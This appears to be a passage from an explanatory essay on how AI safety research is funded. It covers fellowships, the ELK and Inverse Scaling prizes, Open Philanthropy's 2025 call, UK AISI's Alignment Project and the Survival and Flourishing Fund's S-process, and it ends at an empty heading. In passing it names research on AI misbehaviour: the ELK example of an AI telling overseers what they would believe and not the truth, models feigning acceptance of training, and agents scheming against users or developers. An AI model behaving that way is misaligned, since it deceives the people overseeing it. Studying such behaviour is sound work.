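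The fellowship's five years of funding were long enough for most doctorates, unlike the two-year grants in Open Philanthropy's 2021 alignment call. Fellows had "a broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable, and met once or twice a year. Open Philanthropy steered them mainly through selection, looking for academic ability and for students who wanted to make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research.

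The 2021 fellows had different interests. Jesse Mu wanted to use language to make models easier to interpret, and Tan Zhi-Xuan studied how a machine could infer human goals. Meena Jagadeesan worked on the incentives that automated decisions create. Jared Quincy Davis wanted to apply machine learning to problems such as structural biology, which is not closely related to AI safety. A call with four named topics would probably have excluded some of this work.

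Among the fellows, Collin Burns has the best-documented later work. He was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley when he won, and less than three years later he was presenting OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization. His career doesn't show what the fellowship changed, because he was already interested in trustworthy AI, and a student who can win one of five places among 397 applicants will probably do well without it. As with the 2015 and 2021 calls, there is no public list of rejected applicants to compare with the winners.

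The freedom may also have affected doctoral students less than it would have affected established scientists. The Dutch interviews found that doctoral students need publishable results to graduate and find a job. A fellowship removes the need to please a grant panel for five years, but the student must still satisfy a supervisor, a dissertation committee and future employers.

### Payment after the result

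A prize funder pays only when someone succeeds, so it does not need to judge who is likely to succeed, and the entrants bear the risk. If an attempt costs £2,000 and has a one-in-five chance of winning, the prize must be worth at least £10,000 for an entrant to expect to break even. Some prizes attract far more spending than they pay out. In the contest for the first private suborbital spaceflight, 26 teams spent a total of more than $100 million for a prize of $10 million.

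Entrants in a prize competition invest before they know whether they will be paid, so they need to know exactly what they must do to win. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed part of his payment until 1773.

The Royal Agricultural Society of England avoided many such disputes by testing machines in the field. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the society's annual competitions from 1839 to 1939, which drew 15,032 entries and gave 1,986 awards. The society published its list of prizes a year ahead. Judges tried reapers on working farms and used an instrument to measure the force each plough needed. They withheld a prize if no machine was good enough. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a machine that bound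 sheaves of corn, and a year later they awarded it to an improved version of a machine they had rejected.

It is hard to tell whether such prizes cause inventions, because a society may offer them for subjects that are already advancing quickly. From 1856 to 1872, however, the agricultural society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. Brunt and colleagues give most weight to these years because the society could not choose categories in response to the latest inventions. Each additional medal on offer was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and with 18% more patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign that they were valuable. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%.

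These results are less certain than they look. Over the whole century, neither medals nor money had a statistically significant effect on patents, and some of the medal results weakened when the analysis also accounted for the money on offer. Inventors may also have held back their ideas until their category's turn came.

There is some evidence that prizes have a signalling effect. Among inventors who patented farm machinery but never entered a competition, a gold medal was associated with 36% more patents that owners kept in force. Brunt and his co-authors think these inventors learned from the list of prizes where there was money to be made. They found no sign that inventors had switched from other kinds of machine, and concluded in 2011 that switching could not explain the rise in patents. In the journal version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) more cautiously say that switching explains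 part of the rise.

Medals worked because winners had machines to sell. The prize money covered only about a third of the price of one machine, but a medal was good advertising. *Prestige and Profit* finds that at another English body, the Royal Society of Arts, inventors of commercially valuable items typically took out patents and ignored the society's prizes. Most AI safety research has no buyers, so a prize has to offer enough money or reputation to justify the work by itself.

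### Asking an AI what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation where METR began, ran a prize in early 2022 for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer.

Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but the person watching the screen still sees what looks like the diamond. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to tell that person the truth.

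Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why the obvious method, training the AI on questions whose answers people already know, does not make it prefer the truth. The AI could do well in this training by saying what is true or by saying what a person would believe, and these answers are the same whenever people are right. They differ only when people are wrong, which is when an honest answer matters most.

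Entrants had to propose a training method, and ARC tried to think of a situation where it would fail. For example, an entrant might suggest penalising slow answers, on the theory that imitating a person takes longer than reporting the truth. ARC had already described a case that defeats this idea. If the AI's picture of the world is vastly more complicated than a person's, translating it into human terms could take longer than working out what a person would think.

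*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered at least $5,000 for any method that survived every counterexample on its list, even if ARC could then think of a new counterexample. It set aside $50,000 for an idea that ARC had not considered and that looked very promising or took ingenuity to defeat. ARC warned that the rules "aren't fully precise" and that awards were at its discretion, so it offered to look at rough outlines and say whether they were on the right track. ARC also gave $11,000 for earlier proposals.

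Like a directed call, the prize steered entrants towards certain methods. ARC suspected that better training data alone would not solve the problem and that a solution would have to involve looking inside the model. It applied a higher standard to proposals that relied only on the model's behaviour.

The first round of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) ELK contest brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC paid eight of them a total of $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks won the largest award, $20,000. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal, which is good pay for a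 weekend's work but not for a month's.

Nobody won $50,000, so by ARC's own standard the contest produced many useful partial ideas and no breakthrough. A moderator of a forum for alignment researchers later said they knew of no new proposal that had seemed extremely promising. But ARC also wanted people to understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and a contest was a cheap way to find them. One person who tried it had almost no technical education and thought a basic understanding of deep learning was nearly enough to follow the report.

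Later research did not obviously build on the winning entries. ARC moved on to a mathematical question it considered central to ELK: how to make precise the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. In December 2022 Burns, the Open Phil fellow, and three co-authors published a different approach. They looked inside language models for a signal that assigned opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, without using any human answers. The fellowship gave Burns support and freedom, but he was already interested in such questions before ARC announced its prize, so the work can't be clearly credited to either form of funding.

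### Tests that bigger models failed

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022 with findings published in 2023, had a question that was much easier to check. Language models usually do better on a task as they get larger. The organisers, a group of researchers including Ethan Perez, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models did worse, hoping to find faults that would become more serious as AI advanced.

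Entrants submitted sets of test questions, which the organisers ran on models of increasing size. One winning task told the model to redefine a symbol, for example to treat π as 462, and then asked for the first digit of π. The right answer is 4, but larger models were more likely to answer 3, apparently because they had learned the usual value too well. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none won a grand or second prize.

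Researchers at Google then ran the eleven tasks on models trained with about five times as much computation. Performance still worsened steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again in the largest models, and on one it improved throughout. For example, if a small model got 60% of the answers right, a medium one 50% and a large one 40%, the contest would have recorded a clear decline, but a still larger model might get 75%.

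The decline shown in the entries was real across the models that the organisers had used, but a trend over that limited range was a poor guide to future models, which were the reason for the contest. The organisers drew a similar lesson in their own paper. To award a prize, judges need a result they can measure now, and in AI safety that may not be the result that matters.

### Problems that fit neither form

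Funding people suits questions that nobody can yet state precisely, and work that needs more than a few years to produce results. But it gives the funder little control over whether neglected topics get studied. A funder that wanted more research on AI that accepts correction could not ask HHMI-style investigators for it, and would have to find people who already cared about the subject. HHMI and the Spinoza prize also chose people with outstanding records, so they could not help a newcomer. Open Philanthropy supported newcomers, but it had to pick them by promise, and about 99% of applicants were unsuccessful.

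Prizes can reach people whom the funder has never heard of, provided that an attempt costs little. The ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve visual puzzles, is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. It drew 1,455 teams in 2025, according to ARC Prize, and its grand prize went unclaimed. Computers could score the 15,154 entries, which were too many for a panel to read. The ELK prize needed human judges, but entrants needed only time to think. Few people can pay to train a large model in the hope of winning a prize. A funder could pay part of the cost in advance, and economists are still working out when it is worthwhile to combine advance funding with a prize. The Sloan Foundation gave $966,417 in 2025 for a study comparing grants with prizes and similar rewards.

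Checking other people's results is hard to fund, whether through grants to people or through prizes. In Myers and Tham's survey, only 17% of professors chose greater accuracy or reliability as one of their two priorities, and neither longer nor larger grants raised that share. Prizes for new findings do not pay for checking either. The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded the people who found the declines in performance, but the Google researchers who showed that most of those declines did not last had to use their employer's money and computers.

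## The broad alignment calls of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy named four research directions in 2021. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 areas of technical AI safety and set aside roughly $40 million for grants over five months, with more available if enough good applications came in. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million partly funded by companies, charities and other public bodies. Both calls covered much of the field, but Open Philanthropy ranked its topics by how much it wanted to fund them, while UK AISI arranged its topics by academic discipline to attract researchers from other fields.

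### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy's staff drew up the list with their technical advisers. They starred eight areas they were especially eager to fund and put a dagger beside three for which they would set a high bar. They advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally pick one with a star. They expected to fund some work outside the list, but gave priority to proposals on it.

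| Group | Areas | Starred | Daggered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Finding situations in which a model breaks its developer's rules |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Models that only pretend to accept their training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Reading a model's internal signals to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of very rare bad behaviour |
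| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New ways to align systems far more capable than people |

Half of the favourites were in the first group, where one team tries to make a model behave safely and another looks for cases where it doesn't. Interpretability, which makes up most of the transparency group, had the longest list of topics but only one star, for applying its methods to practical tasks. Both areas in the last group had daggers. One covered entirely new research agendas, and the other covered work on what the risks from powerful AI are and which research would reduce them. These two areas were the most likely to produce arguments against the rest of the list.

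Open Philanthropy described the areas on the list as "biased toward" those its grant evaluators knew, and did not present the list as a ranking of importance. In a guide posted on the Alignment Forum, Open Philanthropy (2025) explained that its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones on new agendas. A dagger could therefore mean that the funder had nobody to judge the work. That is a sensible reason for a small staff to be cautious, but it makes money hardest to get for the ideas least familiar to them. To help applicants with such ideas, Open Philanthropy said it would consider planning grants of three or six months to pay for developing a full proposal.

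### How a ranked list narrows a broad call

A ranking influences which proposals people write and then which ones the funder accepts, and the two effects compound. Suppose 210 researchers each have an idea for a project, ten in every area. Without any marks, the eight starred areas would receive 80 proposals (38%). Now suppose the marks lead half of the other 130 researchers to propose a project in a starred area instead. The starred areas then receive 145 proposals, the unmarked areas 50 and the daggered areas 15. If the funder accepts 30% of the starred proposals, 20% of the unmarked and 5% of the daggered, it makes about 44, 10 and 1 awards. The starred areas end up with four-fifths of the grants, although they are only eight of the 21 areas on the list.

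The real effect may have been weaker, because applying took little effort. The first stage was a 300-word expression of interest, and researchers could submit as many as they liked, so they could propose both a daggered idea and a starred one. Some of the apparent movement between areas would also be relabelling, because the areas overlap and an applicant could describe the same experiment on a model's internal signals under several of them.

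The descriptions of each area probably steered applicants as much as the marks did. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) lists eligibility criteria, desirable features and sample projects, about a hundred in all. Teams working on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, had to test whether someone with full access to the model's weights could recover that knowledge. For research on rule-breaking, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursued a forbidden goal, and cared more about accidental triggers than deliberate attacks. A computer security researcher who studied deliberate attacks could meet these conditions with a fairly small change of direction, the kind Myers found scientists willing to make.

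The call also offered different kinds of grants to attract different people. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million. The smallest might pay for access to a company's models or for rented computers, and the largest could fund a new research organisation. Open Philanthropy offered start-up money to academics who were opening a laboratory or still looking for a post, which could shape what a group studied for years. It limited overhead to 10% of direct costs, less than the 15% the Future of Life Institute had allowed, though it was willing to structure some grants as gifts to universities that charged more.

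Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, but in practice they needed a background in machine learning. When a would-be applicant asked on a forum why proposals failed, the answers under Open Philanthropy's (2025) launch post included ignoring the eligibility criteria, not knowing earlier work and having no experience of machine learning projects. People without that experience were advised to find a collaborator or mentor who had it.

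### From $46 million to $157 million

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, reports that the organisation made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, totalling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Berger attributes the increase partly to the call. He also credits better AI models, which made safety experiments easier to run, and a new approval process that let staff decide faster on applications to the call. The increase of $111 million is almost three times the call's planned budget, so the call either grew well beyond its plan or was only one of several sources of growth.

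Berger's figure of $46 million for 2024 also makes it less certain that evaluations took most of Open Philanthropy's technical money that year. The outside analyst who put evaluations at 68% of technical grants had counted only $28 million in total. If Berger's figure covers the same kinds of grant, the analyst missed $18 million, and the share for evaluations could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the missing money went to them, to 80%, if all of it did.

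Berger does not break down the 2025 total by research area, so it is unclear whether the stars increased the starred areas' share. Some individual grants are public. Good Ventures records $1.1 million for Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. Such a grant can give newcomers experienced colleagues as well as money. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, won two grants, according to a university notice reposted by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

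The staff may be able to judge more kinds of work as the team grows. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for junior grantmakers who would investigate applications and help to shape future calls. MATS trains AI safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy made an early grant of $250,000 to the project that became MATS. Evaluators who trained in a programme that the funder supports may, however, know much the same topics as the current staff.

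### Was there too little alignment in it?

One commenter on the guide's Alignment Forum post praised the call but regretted that it put so little emphasis on alignment itself, meaning research on how to build a system that does what its developer intends. Only one of the 21 areas, new training methods to stop models from breaking their rules, seemed to the commenter to be mainly about this. Most of the others covered testing models or basic science that might be useful later.

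The commenter wanted more work on training AI with the help of other AI systems that check its work, and on training that discourages a system from pursuing rewards through long chains of actions its supervisors can't follow. The commenter also wanted researchers to build a complete system that combined several safety techniques and show that it was both useful and safe. The commenter admitted that this research needed models close to the best available and a lot of computing, would yield fewer papers per dollar, and suited companies better than universities. But the commenter thought some researchers at universities and non-profits should still attempt it, because those institutions were so much larger than the companies' laboratories.

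A second commenter doubted that such grants would change anything. Companies would find a training method without outside help if it made their products better, and they would not adopt it if it only reduced a risk they had not yet seen. In the commenter's view, a funder should therefore support long shots, or research that showed companies the danger of doing without the method.

The two commenters disagreed mainly about whether practice matters. The first had helped develop one of the methods, and so had an interest in the answer but also knew the practical difficulties. This commenter argued that a company's first attempt to use the method would go badly unless researchers had already worked out how supervisors should give their approval at each step. If so, early outside research would determine whether the method was ready when companies needed it. The second commenter later conceded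 being at least somewhat wrong, and agreed that the call had left out some promising research on AI systems debating each other. The exchange supports the criticism on that point, but two people's comments cannot show how the field as a whole viewed the list.

Berger also warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. A list with stars, eligibility rules and sample projects carries some of that risk, but the call reduced it by accepting ideas from outside the list.

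### The Alignment Project's questions for other disciplines

UK AISI's researchers and their collaborators set the topics for the Alignment Project. They had two broad aims: to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and to prevent harm from systems that do. Under these aims they set questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists cryptography, computational complexity and cognitive science among the subjects. A complexity theorist could go straight to the relevant questions without first learning how AI safety researchers divide up their field.

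UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought AI safety researchers "currently underrate", while Open Philanthropy favoured areas its staff knew. But familiarity also affected UK AISI's list. UK AISI described some areas in much more detail than others, and explained that this mostly reflected what its teams had worked on. For example, many of the questions about alignment concerned debate between AI systems and other ways to help people supervise them. UK AISI told readers not to take the detail as a sign of priority, but the detail could still steer applicants, because precise questions are easier to answer than vague ones.

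This design also spares researchers much of the loss involved in changing topic. An economist who applies the theory of incentives to AI keeps her methods, her reputation and many of her colleagues. In Myers's terms, the call moves the topic closer to the scientist. But researchers may propose a favourite method for a problem it does not fit, and a funder needs reviewers who know both subjects to notice this.

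### Eight hundred applications in about a week

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and announced 60 awards in February 2026. By then new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million.

UK AISI staff known as research sponsors judged the first stage, assessing each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that a proposal had to pass on all five. This is nearly the opposite of the champion rule, since one serious weakness could rule out an idea that a reviewer loved. A project far from existing research is likely to look weak on feasibility, so this requirement may have worked against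 some of the unusual ideas the call was trying to attract.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and scheduled results for 17 September. Each application could contain up to 1,200 words on the problem, the deliverables and the budget. If every applicant used the full allowance and the sponsors met their target, they had almost a million words to read in a week. Some first readings probably had to be brief, and about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants failed at this stage.

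Each shortlisted applicant then had several weeks with a research sponsor, who helped improve the aims, methods and budget. For a mathematician new to AI safety, this advice may have been as useful as the money. Sponsors could also steer projects towards the institute's interests. UK AISI excluded sponsors from the final assessment so that they could not favour proposals they had helped to write. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 of the 101. These independent judges had a real choice, but only among proposals that the institute's staff had already selected and helped to improve.

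| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Alignment Project, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the topics | Staff and technical advisers | UK AISI's researchers and collaborators |
| How the list guided applicants | Stars and daggers | Questions for each discipline |
| First application | 300 words | Up to 1,200 words |
| Who judged | The funder's staff | UK AISI's staff, then outside reviewers and a board |
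| Usual grant | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Background expected | Machine learning experience, or a mentor who had it | Relevant expertise and a record of completed work |

### Who came from outside

UK AISI says the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement gives no totals by field. It describes three projects in detail. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, will study how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, and how a system's behaviour changes with what its designers let it remember. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. The third project is led by LawZero,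 a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI that weighs evidence but has little capacity to act on its own.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, who work in management science and engineering, and John Duchi, a statistician and electrical engineer. These names suggest that the call reached well beyond the usual AI safety organisations. They probably make its reach look wider than it was, because UK AISI chose its three examples to show the portfolio's range, and a department publicises its own winners.

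Winning a grant also does not show that a researcher has changed direction. Silverstein had already developed her training method with a colleague. The new work is to run it at a larger scale and test whether it can steer a model towards aligned behaviour. If it can, alignment gains a tool from physics. If it only speeds up training, the grant will have paid for work that companies would gladly fund. ARPA-E had more success than other agencies at getting newcomers to change direction, but it named its engineering problems precisely, and the British questions left applicants more room to continue their existing work.

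Some of the Alignment Project's rules also made it harder for researchers to change fields. UK AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, and only 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. It would not pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Grants could support doctoral students during a project but not for a full four-year doctorate. UK AISI also told career changers that they were less likely to succeed without a record of relevant work. A tenured economist could manage under these conditions, but a young cognitive scientist who needed a year to learn machine learning would have found it difficult.

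The two calls also shared some people. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, was one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, who help to guide its direction, according to UK AISI. Bengio was another, and his organisation won a grant. That does not mean he helped to choose the winners, and UK AISI said it took conflicts of interest into account from the first stage. But in a field this small, most experts are also potential applicants, as the Future of Life Institute had found in 2015.

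### Company money in a public fund

The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business, all of which sell AI or the means to run it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. A company that pays for research on its own products can bias the results without interfering in any project. Its call may leave out the question of whether to build powerful systems at all, as OpenAI's 2023 call did. Researchers who hope for its next grant, or for access to its models, may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

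Two of the project's rules give this worry some basis. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, and limits on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project. UK AISI advised applicants to check before releasing results. The rules are not evidence that any company has blocked a project or a paper, but they left applicants unsure how freely they could publish. A single publication policy for all the backers would have removed that uncertainty.

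There are also good arguments for accepting the money. A public body, not a company, wrote the topics. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its contribution will not influence the choice of projects and will only allow the fund to support more of them. This is plausible for the first round, because UK AISI announced OpenAI's support along with the winners, months after it had drawn up the shortlist. If the full £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 grants of that size. Greenberg reports for the news site DIGIT that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, argued that progress on alignment was too slow and that the field needed governments, companies, philanthropists and investors to work together.

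Companies do pay for some research that could embarrass them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners who shared more than $5 million, among them Apollo Research, which will build monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users or developers. But the fund's calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of agents and synthetic content, which are narrower subjects than those a British public body included in the Alignment Project. Half of the fund's subjects concern what criminals or terrorists might do with AI more than what an AI might do by itself.

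For-profit applicants could receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the company. This may help a safety start-up grow, but investors need a product that will sell. As with the Air Force's awards, this requirement excludes research whose main result is a warning.

### The second round

When UK AISI announced the winners, it said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. In March, its *Our priority research areas* still included this plan. By August, UK AISI had announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

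The notice gives no reason. The money may have run out. In February UK AISI described the £27 million as the total available, but by August it reported having awarded more than that in the first round alone. In that case, a second round would have needed new contributions. The notice sends applicants to UK AISI's *Grants*, which describes a Challenge Fund with awards of up to £200,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum, for a broader set of AI security problems.

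The change matters most to people new to the subject. UK AISI had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals for later rounds, but it gave no individual feedback to those rejected at the first stage. That left about 700 teams, which had worked out how their expertise might apply to alignment, with no comments on their ideas and no date to try again. A cryptographer with an idea about AI oversight has fewer places to submit it than the rejected applicants in Sweden had.

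The winners face a similar problem a little later, because most of their projects will end within two years, about when a newcomer starts to produce good work in an unfamiliar field. Some could turn to Coefficient Giving, but its evaluators prefer topics they know, and Berger warned in March 2026 that the organisation's spending on AI might not increase dramatically that year.

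## A single dominant funder, and a process with many judges

When the Alignment Project's grants run out, its winners will have more places to apply than the Future of Life Institute's winners had in 2015. A small group of philanthropies provides most of the AI safety funding in 2026 that doesn't come from companies or governments. The figures below come mainly from an informal tally that an outside observer compiled that summer, and several are guesses.

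| Funder | Recent giving | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $157m for technical research in 2025; total for AI safety may more than double in 2026 | Some grants are not public |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m in 2025; about $350m in 2026 if the first half's pace continues | Mostly advises other donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1bn planned for 2026 | Covers all its causes, including life sciences |
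| Macroscopic | Up to $100m planned for 2026 | Also funds causes such as animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34m in 2025; $20–40m planned for 2026 | Includes some work unrelated to AI |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20m planned for its first round | Pools money from other funders |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6m a year in the past | No report on its grants since early 2024 |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's budget, also gives through Lightcone Commons. So does Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

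The Longview estimate is the least reliable. A running total on Longview's website grew from $89m to $266m in six months, and the observer doubled that growth. If the older total was out of date, some of the growth happened before 2026. The forecast for Coefficient Giving is also hard to reconcile with Berger's warning in March that its AI spending might not rise dramatically. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the biggest newcomer, but its AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

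Smaller funders have begun to issue their own directed calls. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes one worth about $10m for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

### Could anyone else pay?

A list of funders shows little about how much a research group depends on any one of them. One adviser to wealthy donors, who would like to see a second funder as large as Coefficient Giving, proposes a better test, which is whether another funder could replace a group's main one if it left. Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory, would probably fail. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for 89 organisations combined in 2025. Even if the grant has to last three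 years, replacing it would take about a third of that fund's annual round.

The adviser also says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder, which overstates the gap with the largest of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was more than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical research, and Longview directed more. But Coefficient Giving also pays for policy work and training, so the gap is wider than this comparison suggests.

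Most of Coefficient Giving's grants begin with its own search, not with an application. Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, suggesting research agendas to promising people and steering applicants towards larger plans. Jason Gross, a researcher, once asked him for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1m, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software is correct. They told him they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

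An open call would probably have either funded the $10,000 experiment or rejected it. A grantmaker who talks to researchers can change a project before anyone writes it down. This gives the funder more influence than a list of topics does, and it leaves outsiders less to examine, because there is no published scope to criticise and nobody can count the people the grantmaker never approached.

### What a large staff can do

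Coefficient Giving's employees defend its approach by pointing to staff expertise. A colleague of Mendel's wrote that without him the organisation would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else there knew those subjects as well. Mendel wrote better descriptions of them for the 2025 call, and could judge proposals faster and defend unusual ones. He also says that generalists often take over the non-technical work on a large grant, such as checking whether an organisation has a healthy board. A foundation with two employees has too few people to divide its work this way.

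Such staff are scarce. By Mendel's account, the technical team tripled in a year, but in late 2025 it still had only three grant investigators, or roughly one for every $50m it gave out. When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel his job, it had no other candidate left. People who could do the work usually prefer to stay in research, and the organisation has been reluctant to lower its standards much. Favaloro had blamed slow spending in 2024 on a lack of both staff and good proposals. Mendel's experience suggests that the shortage of staff partly explains the shortage of proposals, since a grantmaker with enough time can help to create them.

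If capable grantmakers are this rare, a second large funder might hire them away from the first. The adviser who wants a second funder concedes this, and expects new foundations to make worse grants for a while. Several funders also have to spend time coordinating, or two of them may pay the same group for the same work. Warren Buffett avoided these problems in 2006 by pledging most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting another large foundation. The adviser regards that as a missed chance to have two foundations, and notes that Buffett has since left the Gates Foundation out of his estate plans.

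Having many funders also makes it easier for a harmful project to find money. Suppose such a project applies to five funders, each with a 10% chance of missing the danger. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% with a single funder. But good projects also become more likely to find money. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, a single funder turns it down 40% of the time, while all five do so only about 1% of the time. Both results assume that the funders judge independently. If they all hire from the same circle, the results will be closer to those for a single funder.

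### Blind spots, caution and falling share prices

The colleague who praised Mendel's expertise also thought that Coefficient Giving was probably neglecting other areas as large as interpretability and theory because it had nobody to develop them. A commenter on Mendel's post was more critical, arguing that the organisation could fund the work that people with a deep understanding of the hardest alignment problems would choose, but mostly doesn't because few of its grantmakers share that understanding. Conversations rarely correct this, since most people who talk to a grantmaker want money for something specific. The commenter was judging from three conversations with the organisation and had a firm view about which research mattered, so the criticism is weak evidence that the portfolio is wrong. It is consistent with the 2025 call, though, which set a high bar for new agendas that the organisation's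 staff found hard to judge.

*Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) argues that job and funding incentives in AI safety are biased against ambitious research. Theorem is a counterexample, because the funder asked for more ambition than the applicant had. One reply to Braun warned that ambition had probably made some interpretability research worse by encouraging people to overstate their progress.

A dominant funder can influence organisations without asking them for anything. The adviser to donors has sat in strategy meetings where someone asked, "What will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Nobody has measured how often such questions change decisions. The adviser also runs a consultancy and a small fund, which could both gain if donors spread their money more widely.

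When a funder gets into trouble, everyone who depends on it suffers too. The collapse of the FTX Foundation, the charity of a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, did serious damage even though the foundation supplied a fairly small part of the field's funding. Having more funders would reduce this risk only if they did not all lose money at the same time. Stan reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026).

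That could create several funders as large as Coefficient Giving, but much of their money would depend on the share prices of the companies whose products the research examines. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One person Chen consulted cited an estimated 10% chance that the leading companies' value or revenue would fall by 80% within two years, and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that such a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI slowed down.

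### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets nearly all its money from Jaan Tallinn but spreads its decisions among many judges, whom it calls "recommenders". It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

An applicant first needs a "speculation grant", a quick award that any one of a group of trusted individuals can approve. Tallinn then recruits recommenders. In the 2021 round, according to one recommender, he looked for varied perspectives and a mix of old and new participants, and chose partly at random.

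Each recommender estimates how the value of further money to each applicant declines. In the simplest version the recommender enters two numbers: *a*, the value of the first dollar, and *b*, the sum at which another dollar would be worth nothing. The value of the next dollar, once the applicant has received *x*, is:

v(x) = a × (1 − x ÷ b)

A third setting bends this line into a curve, for example when an applicant needs most of the money before any of it is useful. The software shows where recommenders disagree. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss, then revise their numbers until the last meeting ends.

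The donor fills in similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values money allocated by each one's judgement. The software then hands out the budget in steps of about $1,000. At each step, it assigns the money to the recommender the donor values most at that point, and then to the applicant that recommender values most. Every curve then moves down a little, and the software repeats the step until the money is gone. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

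### Two recommenders and three applicants

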